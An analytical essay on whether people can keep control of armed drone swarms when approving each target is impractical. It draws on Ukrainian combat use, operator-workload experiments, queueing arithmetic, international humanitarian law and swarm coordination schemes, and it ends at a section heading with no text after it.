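# Human control of weapon swarms when people cannot approve each target

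## What per-target approval means and what a swarm is

Per-target approval requires a person to select or approve each target before a weapon attacks it. This rule is easy to follow when one pilot steers one drone and watches through its camera. It is harder to follow with a swarm, which is a group of machines that coordinate towards a common goal and that a person directs as a group. Armed forces in several countries are testing or using swarms, and part of the long debate about autonomous weapons now concerns what human control of a whole swarm could consist of.

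Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, used many drones but no swarm. Volodymyr Zelensky, in the President of Ukraine's *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025), said it used 117 drones "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved". Burak Oktenli's legal commentary for the Lieber Institute, *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), also describes an operation reportedly flown with one pilot per drone. Ukrainian agents had smuggled the small drones into Russia inside wooden cabins, which hired truck drivers parked near the airfields. The operators had gathered at a control point, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*. They flew the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks, which carried video out and commands back, as Kateryna Bondar explains in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s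 Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*.

There were as many pilots as drones, so a person could look at each target aircraft before diving a drone into it. It is less certain that a person did so every time. Bondar thinks image-recognition software probably helped the pilots in the final seconds, but found no public confirmation that any drone struck on its own. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* instead describes each drone going to full power and striking once its camera image matched a stored target. The Ukrainian statements don't describe individual strikes, so both accounts could be true of different drones.

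One operator can now start a small Ukrainian drone attack on a Russian trench without anyone steering each drone to its target. To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* carries the Wall Street Journal's account of one such attack, which comes from a Ukrainian officer. A reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs fly as a team. The operator assigns them an area to search for a Russian position and gives "the command to engage when it is spotted". The reconnaissance drone then plots a route for the bombers, and the drones' software determines which bomber releases its bombs and when.

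### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, defines a swarm as a group of systems that interact with one another and act as one body in pursuit of a shared goal. The number of drones matters little. The operator steers the whole group or parts of it, rather than controlling every unit separately as in an ordinary multi-robot system. The units coordinate the rest through a leader or through exchanges between neighbours. Verbruggen calls an attack by many machines with no internal coordination a "proto-swarm".

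By that test, most of what newspapers call swarms would not qualify. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, reviewed several examples, including the light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, where every drone flew a programmed pattern, and a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy, where people controlled the drones remotely. Verbruggen concluded that nobody had yet used a true swarm in battle. That was reasonable in early 2021, but the Ukrainian trench attacks have since made it out of date.

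The same confusion surrounds Russia's nightly raids with Shahed attack drones. Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), points out that a hundred drones on pre-programmed routes form a large salvo. They become something close to a swarm when they exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change course as a group. Drones following a synchronised plan without communicating look much the same from the ground. Veselov finds no public evidence that Shaheds in the hundreds redistribute targets in flight. He also excludes Spider's Web from the definition, because its coordination was planned in advance.

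Scientific American instead calls a mass launch a swarm when the drones fly without continuous human steering and can identify targets themselves. This definition seems to measure a different property, how much each drone does alone. A weapon with that property is usually called an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated, it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Such weapons are older than swarms. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives the example of the Goalkeeper and Phalanx air-defence guns, which fire at incoming projectiles based on sensor readings.

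Per-target approval and swarming are separate issues. A single drone that picks its own target raises the question of approval even though it isn't in a swarm. Drones in a swarm can divide up routes and search areas among themselves and still wait for a person to approve each strike. The hard cases are swarms that are also autonomous weapons.

### Groups in use in 2026

The best-documented swarm software used in combat comes from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, which made the system in the trench attack. The officer who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said in 2025 that one unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had used it with as many as eight. The company had tested it with 25 drones and was preparing a test with more than 100. Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines and later to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure.

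Much of the appeal is that it saves labour. A mission takes three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator), and the officer said it would otherwise need nine. These figures come from the manufacturer and one of its users, but they are specific and had changed little a year later. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the Journal that the operations fall short of what many people would call a full swarm. In August 2026 Veselov still wrote of three, eight or 25 systems, and judged that neither Ukraine nor Russia had reached coordinated swarming at scale.

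Several other reports describe one person running several drones, which need not coordinate with each other. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, assigns a single operator to a raid by five bomber drones because of a shortage of people. In *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a system for carrying cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, software calculates routes that avoid collisions, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

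Russian developers appear to be pursuing something similar. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, an unnamed defence-industry source told the news agency TASS that Russian forces have tested new drone-control software in combat. The source said the software lets one operator control several attack drones, switching between them while the others cruise.

Flying drones as a group does not by itself remove per-target approval. If an armed version of the Ukrainian cargo system worked the same way, a person would still steer each drone at the end and could still judge each target, while the other drones waited.

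Chinese claims involve far larger groups. On 20 January 2026, state television showed a test by the National University of Defense Technology and reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) add in *PLA Watch 14* that the system assigns tasks by algorithm and shifts drones between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation says one person can control its swarm of 96 drones. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, reports that the company's engineers said on video that the drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal". Both claims come from parties with an interest in impressing an audience, and neither describes use in combat.

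The United States is developing software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays a 19 November announcement about the program, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The announcement does not specify the size of the fleet or who would approve an attack.

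In public reports, coordinated groups used in combat have fewer than ten drones, and groups of a hundred or more appear only in tests and announcements.

### The steps of an attack and the place of a person in them

An attack on a target has three steps: identifying it, selecting it and engaging it. Identifying the target means that a person or machine recognises an object in the sensor picture as, say, a tank. Selecting it means choosing that tank from the objects in view to attack. Engaging it means using force against it. An engagement here is one use of force against one target, so a swarm that hits twelve vehicles has carried out twelve engagements, even if its operator gave one order.

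People usually describe the human role by reference to a "loop", the cycle that runs from sensing to attack. The labels have no single official definition, but common usage is this:

- Human in the loop: the weapon attacks a target only after a person has approved that attack. Per-target approval belongs here.
- Human on the loop: the weapon goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This arrangement is a veto, and it works only if the person acts in time.
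- Human out of the loop: once someone has activated the weapon, it selects and attacks targets with no person supervising or able to intervene.

The labels are useful but leave out much about the person's role. A person can be in the loop for the last step without contributing to the earlier ones, for instance by pressing a button to approve a target that software has found and ranked. Verbruggen warns in the 2019 paper that an operator who makes the final decision to strike may have lost track of the situation or may not critically assess the machine's recommendations.

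For a swarm, the label also depends on whether one is looking at the mission or the engagement. Swarmer says that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. In the trench attack, if the operator gives the command after the reconnaissance drone has found a particular trench, that is per-target approval, and the software settles only the timing and which drone drops the bombs. If the operator gives it beforehand, as a standing instruction to attack any enemy position found in the zone, a person has approved the mission but not the target. The officer's description fits both readings. To know whether a given swarm keeps a human in the loop, one has to ask when the person gave approval and what they approved.

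### The legal duties that approval serves

Per-target approval matters largely because of the checks the person is supposed to make. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed conflicts are fought, gives attackers three duties that affect their choice of targets.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the practical steps that make the other two duties possible. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They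 must also choose means and methods with a view to avoiding, or at least minimising, incidental civilian harm. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

A pilot who studies a video feed before striking can do some of this on the spot by checking that a truck is military and that no family is standing next to it. The timing of these checks matters because the facts can change after planning has finished. Kayser and Pletsch stress that the same person can be a legitimate target or legally protected, depending on context and conduct. For example, a soldier who surrenders becomes protected.

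These duties fall on people. Kayser and Pletsch read the law as requiring that the human user be able to decide, based on the context, whether an intended attack is legal. Oktenli writes that the three principles bind a commander who employs a swarm exactly as they bind one who orders an artillery strike. But a commander who orders a barrage does not approve each soldier or vehicle that the shells hit, and the Protocol does not explicitly require a person to approve targets one at a time. Per-target approval is one method of meeting the duties, and much of the dispute is about whether other methods can meet them equally well.

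Approval also leaves a record of who decided. Oktenli argues that legal responsibility depends on a foreseeable human decision, and that engineers and commanders determine where that decision is made when they design the swarm. If the design never required a human decision, Oktenli writes, a commander cannot identify one afterward.

### The argument against requiring approval of each target

The case for giving up per-target approval, at least for some swarms, has four premises and two conclusions.

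(1) A swarm can need more attack decisions than people can judge in the time available.

(2) Communications cannot always carry the request for approval and the reply.

(3) In some swarms the group settles the target too late for the machines to ask anyone.

So per-target approval is impractical for such swarms.

(4) Armed forces should use such swarms anyway.

So control must take another form.

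Verbruggen's 2019 list of obstacles to controlling swarms already included the ideas behind the first three premises: the mental load on operators, disrupted links between operator and swarm, and the inherent unpredictability of certain kinds of swarm. But Verbruggen treats these as problems for research programmes to address and does not argue for dropping per-target approval.

Premises 1 to 3 are separate claims, and any one of them would be enough to support the first conclusion for the swarms it describes. Suppose that each of 96 drones found a target within the same ten minutes. One operator would then face a decision about every six seconds, even with a flawless radio link. More operators would help with that, but not if an enemy had jammed the swarm's link. Neither more operators nor a better link would help if the drones' software matched drones to targets only in the last moments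 before impact. All three premises are also hedged ("can", "not always", "in some swarms"), so the first conclusion applies only to the kinds of swarms and conditions they describe, and does not justify dropping approval for three drones over a trench with a working link.

Calling per-target approval "impractical" can mean that nobody could carry it out, or that it would take people and time that a force would rather use elsewhere. Swarmer's saving of six people per mission is an example of the second meaning, because a force that approved each target would have to give up that saving. The Spider's Web operation brought enough pilots to follow the rule.

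Premise 4 is a judgement about what armed forces ought to do, so no measurement of operators or radios can establish it. Its supporters point to military need. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and the US Department of War wants to use cheap, expendable drones in mass to deter adversaries. Someone can accept premises 1 to 3 but reject premise 4 and conclude that these swarms should not be used.

Kayser and Pletsch come close to that position for some autonomous weapons. They want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those that people cannot use with meaningful human control, a contested standard that requires people to have real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. In their view, meaningful control requires users to understand what might trigger an attack, know the setting, and be able to limit the weapon's area, duration and types of target. It does not require them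 to approve each target, so a swarm that met these conditions and attacked only objects could pass their test without such approval.

The final step also assumes that some other form of control is good enough, such as a veto, an authorisation that covers an area or a category of target, or orders fixed before launch. The second conclusion has some support if one of these lets people meet their legal duties. If none does, that counts against premise 4, because people can need control without having a way to exercise it.

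## How many target decisions a person can make

Whether people can keep up with a swarm depends on how often it finds a possible target, how long a person needs to judge one, and how many people share the work. These three quantities can be used to partly test premise 1, that a swarm can need more attack decisions than people can make in the time available. Most of the relevant research measures how many robots one person can keep moving and useful, which is slightly different from how many targets a person can judge.

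### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call that number fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the performance back up. Then:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

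If a drone can fly usefully by itself for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, its operator can attend to nine others in turn while it flies. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore ten.

Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge several weaknesses in the measure. A designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the point where it needs help. Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is spent thinking. It also tends to rise as robots are added, because the operator has more to remember. Finally, a task can need fewer robots than a person could control, as when there are only two targets and a third robot would have nothing to do.

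The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption. People solve complex problems one at a time, so when two drones need attention together, one of them waits. A drone also waits if the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell put both delays into the formula:

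fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the drone in the example waits 60 seconds on average, fan-out drops from ten to four. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many drones a given person could handle.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea on twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The sessions lasted 30 minutes and contained either seven or thirteen events that forced the operator to replan. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, and waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. Including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on how the software helped. The drop was smallest when the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected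 within 30 seconds.

Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough. The large share of unnoticed problems may also not apply to approvals, because a request for permission to attack can trigger an alarm, while a drone drifting into danger gives no warning. For approvals, requests waiting in a queue are probably a bigger problem than requests going unnoticed.

### Effort that stays constant and effort that grows

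Telling a whole swarm to search a valley takes one order, whether it has ten drones or a hundred, but steering each drone takes ten times as much work with a hundred as with ten. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, use this difference to describe how hard a swarm is to control. In computer science notation, the effort of the first task is O(1), which means it stays constant as robots are added, and the effort of the second is O(n), which means it grows in proportion to their number. O(n) is typical of robots that "act independently of one another" (Sycara 2016, lecture slides). When robots depend on one another and the operator has to coordinate them by hand, effort grows faster than their number.

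Swarm designers aim to keep the operator's effort constant as the number of drones grows. Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen argue in *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (2021) that managing every drone in detail cancels many of the advantages of a swarm. One of their alternatives is to let the operator "paint" a region on a digital map and leave the drones to divide it up.

Even if giving orders to a larger swarm takes no more effort, the operator may not understand what the swarm is doing. Verbruggen notes that each added unit makes a swarm harder to keep track of, because the possible interactions among the units multiply.

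When a person must approve each target, twice as many possible targets require about twice as many judgements, however well the drones coordinate. Better swarm software therefore widens the gap between the judgements needed and those a person can make. It lets one person send out more drones, which find more possible targets, but that person still needs as long as before to work out whether a truck is military and who is standing next to it.

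Fan-out assumes that a robot performs worse when neglected, but Sycara and colleagues observed that a swarm sometimes performs better if the operator delays the next command, an effect they call "neglect benevolence". Delaying an approval has no such benefit, because a target such as a truck keeps moving and the operator's information goes out of date.

### Ten possible targets a minute

If a swarm reports ten possible targets a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each, every minute of reports takes five minutes to judge. That keeps five people busy without a break. The 30 seconds is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

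In practice, the job needs about eight people rather than five. Cummings and Mitchell report that several studies found significantly worse performance once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Seven people sharing this work would each be busy 71 per cent of the time, just over that limit.

The other reason for slack is that targets arrive at uneven intervals. When several appear together, a queue forms, and the operator needs spare time to clear it. The table shows the effect on one person who takes 30 seconds per judgement on average and so can handle at most two a minute. It uses the standard queueing model, in which targets arrive at random times and judgement times vary.

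| Possible targets per minute | Share of time busy | Average wait before judging starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 1.4 | 70% | 70 seconds |
| 1.6 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 1.8 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 1.9 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |

At two requests a minute, the queue grows without limit. When requests rise from 1.4 to 1.9 a minute, the workload increases by about a third, but the wait becomes eight times as long. If every judgement took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long but would rise in the same way. An operator who seems to be coping can therefore fall far behind after a small increase in the number of targets.

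How long requests wait for a team member depends heavily on how the team divides the work. If ten requests a minute enter one shared queue and the next free person takes the next request, the average wait would be about 18 seconds with six people, five seconds with seven, and less than two seconds with eight. If each of the eight instead handled only the requests from their own eighth of the swarm, the average wait would be 50 seconds, because some people would have a backlog while others sat idle.

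The size of the team also depends heavily on how long each judgement takes. At 15 seconds each, four people could handle ten requests a minute. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to work out and send a solution to a drone that needed help. Judging a target is a different task, but if it took as long, handling ten requests a minute would require 20 people.

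### What the experiments measured

The 70 per cent limit comes partly from an experiment with simulated missiles. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and had to redirect them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, their performance and situational awareness were clearly worse. The task was closer to an attack decision than the tasks in most such studies, but participants were deciding which missile to send and did not have to establish whether the target was lawful.

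The largest trials with real machines took place under OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Two teams built swarms of small ground robots and drones and tested them at army training sites made to look like towns. One team designed its system, CCAST, to let a single operator deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). The other team set out to show that one operator could command more than 150, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

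Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied CCAST at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A "swarm commander" wearing a virtual-reality headset saw a tabletop model of the town, marked with the vehicles and what they had found. The commander started parts of a mission plan that the team had prepared, or ordered a tactic such as surveying a building. Software could then choose which vehicles to send. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. Adams adds that one person could not have driven so many vehicles individually.

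Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Of 12,181 estimates over twelve shifts, 377, or about 3 per cent, showed overload, but the overload came in bursts. On the day official visitors came to watch, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible for the first 35 minutes, and 16 per cent of the estimates in that period showed overload. The longest continuous overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. It came soon after the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. The bursts matter more than the average for attack decisions, because a swarm that reaches a defended area is likely to find many of its targets at about the same time.

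The evidence is narrower than the "Yes!" suggests. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system over four years. On the visitors' day, the commander reached a total of 103 different vehicles only after the team had added 30 simulated ones. Both commanders worked at once to control the largest swarm, which had 140 real vehicles. Other people swapped batteries and watched for safety, and a teammate sometimes told the commander which tactics to order. The researchers also couldn't track eye movements with the headset, so they estimated the visual part of the workload from a model of a different task. That's a serious gap because commanding this swarm was mostly visual work.

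More important for premise 1, the commanders did not have to recognise targets. DARPA put up printed square codes around the town to stand for hostile fighters, non-combatants, explosives and so on. A vehicle's camera read the code, and software looked up what it meant. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more mistakes and add to the commander's workload, and they expect that even a few live video feeds would also add to it. Video had been of little use outdoors at the team's earlier exercises, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. A person who had to approve real targets would need pictures or something equally informative.

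OFFSET gives a hint of what happens when a commander has to make choices one by one. Both commanders said their workload rose when they had to pick individual vehicles for a task instead of leaving the choice to the software. One called it "not only tedious, but error prone" and said it left no attention for higher-level work. In one such case, the commander had to pick out simulated drones from a mixture of real and simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Picking vehicles individually meant that effort grew with their number instead of staying constant, and it was hard even though the commander only had to tell one kind of drone from another.

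More recent work supports the view that no single number describes what an operator can handle. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours, in swarms of 4 to 24. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload. They were less accurate when the swarm had grown by eight or more drones since the previous clip than when its size had stayed the same. When the swarm had just shrunk by two, they tended to report at least as much workload as when a swarm of the smaller size had stayed the same, as if some strain from the larger swarm had carried over. So the same number of drones can be easier or harder to watch depending on the size of the previous swarm. The experiment was small and involved no attack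 decisions, but real swarms also change size suddenly, for instance when the enemy shoots some drones down.

None of these experiments measured how long a person needs to decide properly whether a target is lawful, or how the quality of such decisions changes as they come faster. A commander who can supervise the movement of 100 robots may be able to judge far fewer than 100 targets in the same time. A low fan-out also doesn't show that approval is impossible, because one person can fly the drones while another approves their targets.

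### A hundred drones and five ships

A person approves targets, so the number of drones is a poor guide to the number of approvals needed. If a force sends 100 drones at five warships, a person has to approve five targets. That takes one person two and a half minutes at 30 seconds per ship, or 25 minutes at five minutes per ship, and the person may be able to do much of it before the drones arrive. Someone still needs to withdraw an approval if something changes, for example if a ship surrenders, but there are only five to keep under review.

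Drones often outnumber their targets, because attackers expect to lose many of them to the defences or want several to hit the same target. The simplest version of premise 1, that a large swarm always requires more target decisions than a person can make, is therefore false.

The ratio can also go the other way, since a single reconnaissance drone over a crowded road may report 50 vehicles. People have to judge the candidates they reject as well as those they approve. If only one in five is a proper target, two attacks a minute require ten judgements a minute, the same workload as in the example above. A swarm with poor recognition software, or one in an area full of civilians, would therefore need more people for the same number of attacks, and these are also the conditions in which human judgement matters most.

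If each drone can attack only once, the number of drones limits the number of approvals that lead to an attack. A hundred such drones can use at most 100 approvals, which would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each, plus the time spent on rejected targets. Three people sharing those 50 minutes of work over half an hour would be busy a little over half the time. Ten people would have to work without a pause to finish it in five minutes. The total work is modest for a military operation, but it is difficult because there may be so little time to do it.

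### Adding people

Premise 1 is about what "people" can judge, not what one person can judge, so the obvious reply is to add people. Eight people could handle ten possible targets a minute. If those targets came from 100 drones, there would be one person for about every twelve drones, compared with one pilot per drone in Spider's Web. A force could therefore give up one-to-one piloting and still have a person approve each target.

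People could still approve each target, but this would require more staff and so give up some of the labor savings that make Ukraine's swarm software attractive.

Staffing for the busiest moments is harder. If all 96 drones of a swarm reported a target at once, eight people would need six minutes to judge them all, and one person would need 48. A larger team would finish sooner, but most of its members would have little to do for the rest of the mission. Cummings and Mitchell note that awareness of the situation can also decline when workload is low, through boredom and complacency. A team that has waited two hours may therefore judge targets less well during a six-minute rush.

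People who share a job also have to talk to each other. When the two OFFSET commanders ran the swarm together, they split the town between them. One said sharing the work lowered the workload. The other said it raised the workload, because they had to talk more and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary. A shared queue of target requests could cause similar trouble, since someone who takes the next request may not know what a colleague has just learned about the same street. The figures above leave out this coordination, so they probably somewhat overstate what large teams can do.

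### Sorting and grouping requests

Software can also cut the number of requests, most safely by removing duplicates. If four drones see the same tank, the operator needs to judge it only once. It can also sort the requests so that those about to expire come first. Sorting doesn't reduce the total work, but fewer requests expire while the operator handles ones that could have waited.

Software can go further and filter what the commander sees. The OFFSET interface showed only the most relevant finds unless the commander asked for the rest. When a person must approve each target, a filter that wrongly discards a military truck causes the swarm to miss a target, but not to attack anything unapproved. The greater danger is that the filter hides information the person needs to judge the remaining targets, such as the presence of civilians nearby.

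Grouping targets could save the most time. Suppose an operator sees a convoy of twelve trucks in one picture. Understanding the scene might take 20 seconds and checking each truck another ten, for a total of 140 seconds, whereas twelve separate requests of 30 seconds each would take 360. This is still per-target approval if the operator checks every truck, but not if the operator checks only the first few and approves the whole convoy, which would put an ambulance in ninth place at risk. The difference is hard to detect through the interface, because the operator presses a button once in either case.

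Software meant to help operators can also make them perform worse. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation warned operators of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. The three people who had it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected other problems, and in the busier sessions their drones spent longer in the queue than those of people who had only a plain visual timeline. Software that recommends which targets to approve also risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Operators may approve targets faster partly because they think too little about each one.

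### The missions for which the premise holds

Adding people lets a team make more judgements per minute, but it doesn't make any one judgement faster. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge a target and the chance to act lasts 20 seconds, a thousand operators would not help. Premise 1 is strongest in such cases. The clearest example is defence against a mass of incoming drones or missiles, where the defender may have only seconds for each one. Navies already use guns such as Phalanx for this kind of task, which is relatively easy in one respect because the targets are objects flying at the defender.

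The premise that people cannot approve each target is also plausible when a small crew operates a swarm that searches a wide area for many separate, moving targets and finds most of them within a few minutes. Vehicles scattered among civilian traffic are an example, because the crew must reject many moving candidates. A larger crew could often keep up in these cases, so the military has to show why it could not provide one.

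People can still approve each target when the attack is on a few large targets, such as warships, or on fixed ones they can examine beforehand, such as parked bombers, even if the attacker sends hundreds of drones. They can also do so when the drones can circle for half an hour, which gives a person time to look properly. A few minutes' wait for approval then matters little to the attacker unless the target is about to leave.

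The groups that Ukraine has used in combat, usually of three drones and sometimes of eight, are too small to show that people cannot approve each target. If all eight drones found a target at once, one person would need four minutes to judge the targets, and three people would need a minute and a half. In the earlier example, 96 drones that each find a target within ten minutes would overwhelm one operator, but seven or eight operators sharing a queue could keep up if the pictures reached them and their answers reached the drones.

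## Lost communications and decisions made by the group

Approving a target from a distance takes two messages. The drone sends a person a picture or other sensor data, and the person sends back a yes or no. If either message fails to arrive in time, nobody has approved the target, however many operators are on duty. Premise 2 is that communications cannot always carry these messages, and premise 3 is that some swarms settle on a target too late to send them.

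### Jamming, bandwidth and delay

An enemy jams a radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Hills, buildings and distance can also break a link.

Even a working link can carry too little data. Verbruggen points out that live updates from every drone in a large swarm take up a lot of bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second. Passing the updates through a leader instead adds delay, especially if there are several layers of leaders.

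Approving targets takes less bandwidth than piloting drones. If live video from one drone takes 2 megabits per second, video from 100 drones would take 200, but a link of 2 megabits per second could carry a 200-kilobyte still picture from each of them in 80 seconds. Piloting also requires continuous contact, whereas a request and its answer can get through on a link that works for only a few seconds each minute. Evidence that jamming stops people from flying drones therefore doesn't quite show that it stops them from approving targets. But a still picture may not be enough to judge by, because it won't show whether the people near a truck are loading it or running away from it.

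Delay worsens performance even in a simple task. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around a field to look for 40 coloured targets. They found 19.9 targets on average without delay and 16.7 with a delay of ten seconds in each direction. A display that predicted where each robot would be when a new order took effect raised the figure to 18.9, which was not significantly different from the result without delay.

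Such a display would help less with approvals. Software could easily predict the robots' positions because they moved at a constant speed, but it has no comparable way to predict whether a bus will pull up beside an ammunition truck. With the same delays, a truck driving at 36 km/h would travel 200 metres between the camera recording it and the operator's answer reaching the drone, even if the operator answered instantly.

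### A lone drone loses its link too

All of this can also happen with single drones. Jamming has already changed how people in Ukraine fly them. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots still fly the drones manually, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) describes Ukrainian drones that can complete a mission after Russian jamming has cut them off from the operator.

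If a drone loses its link two seconds before hitting a tank that its pilot picked out, a person has still approved that target. Nobody has approved it if the link fails earlier and the drone's software then picks out the tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example of each. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could lose the data link and keep pursuing a target that the operator had already selected. The Russian V2U can reportedly select and attack targets without any operator. Saying that a weapon works without a link therefore doesn't establish whether a person chooses its target.

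Flying in a group can improve communications. In a mesh network, each drone's radio passes on messages for the others, so a signal can reach the operator in several short hops and take another route if one drone drops out. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes Russian forces using such networks to fly attack drones over Kyiv by live video. In September 2026 they released footage of a strike on a business centre there, filmed despite the jammers deployed throughout the city. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president, a second drone circled nearly three kilometres above and relayed the signal.

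Other links also keep crews connected to their drones. Ukraine's National Guard has turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which gives an enemy no radio signal to jam. According to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026), these now make up 70 per cent of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) reports that crews of the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone, can operate it over satellite internet from a control room anywhere in Ukraine.

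Each of these has a weakness. A separate cable for every drone would probably be awkward for a large swarm. Satellite internet depends on whoever runs the satellites, and Russia turned to mesh radios after SpaceX blocked its unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. A mesh network needs enough drones in the right places, and some have to relay signals instead of attacking. Still, premise 2 is true only in some places and at some times, and a force can make it true less often by spending money on links. But a working link only gives a person the chance to judge a target. In the Kyiv strike, someone apparently watched live video of an office building and hit it anyway.

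### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

Premise 3 applies only to swarms, because it concerns how the members divide the work. Verbruggen distinguishes four forms of coordination, and the best place for a human decision depends on which form the swarm uses.

Under centralised control, one leader, either a drone or a computer on the ground, gives every drone its task. The plan exists in one place before the drones act, so a person can review the list of targets and remove some. Centralised swarms find workable plans quickly and behave more predictably, but losing the leader can cripple them, and orders take a while to reach every drone.

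Hierarchical coordination puts layers of leaders between the top and the individual drones. One person at the top could approve the whole plan, or several people could each approve the targets of one subgroup, which would divide the work of judging targets. If lower leaders can change targets after the person at the top approves the plan, that approval no longer covers every target.

In coordination by consensus, the drones settle the plan among themselves, for instance by voting or by holding an auction that the drone best placed for a task wins. The natural point for a person to intervene is after the drones reach a result and before they attack. The software would treat the result as a proposal, and any drone that still had a link could send it to the operator. Verbruggen notes that people cannot easily see a consensus forming from the drones' local exchanges, so the operator may have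 little warning before a proposal arrives and will need time to understand it.

In emergent coordination, each drone responds to the drones around it, and an overall pattern results without a plan, so there is no list of targets for a person to review. But a particular drone still releases each bomb, and its software can wait for a person's approval before it does so. Per-target approval is therefore possible here too, though it requires a link to every drone that might attack, either directly or through its neighbours.

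No form of coordination inherently prevents a person from approving targets, but approval is impossible if the drones settle on a target three seconds before impact and the person needs thirty.

Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that operational military swarms were "still a few decades away". That estimate was too long for small groups, since Ukrainian units were using Swarmer's software in combat within six years. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in November 2026 that it was working to scale up group control of drones. In the Swarmer attack, a reconnaissance drone plots the route for the bombers, which looks closer to a swarm with a leader than to a decentralised one. Verbruggen worries most about decentralised swarms, especially emergent ones, and there is still no good public evidence that a large one has been used in combat.

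### Emergence and the limits of testing

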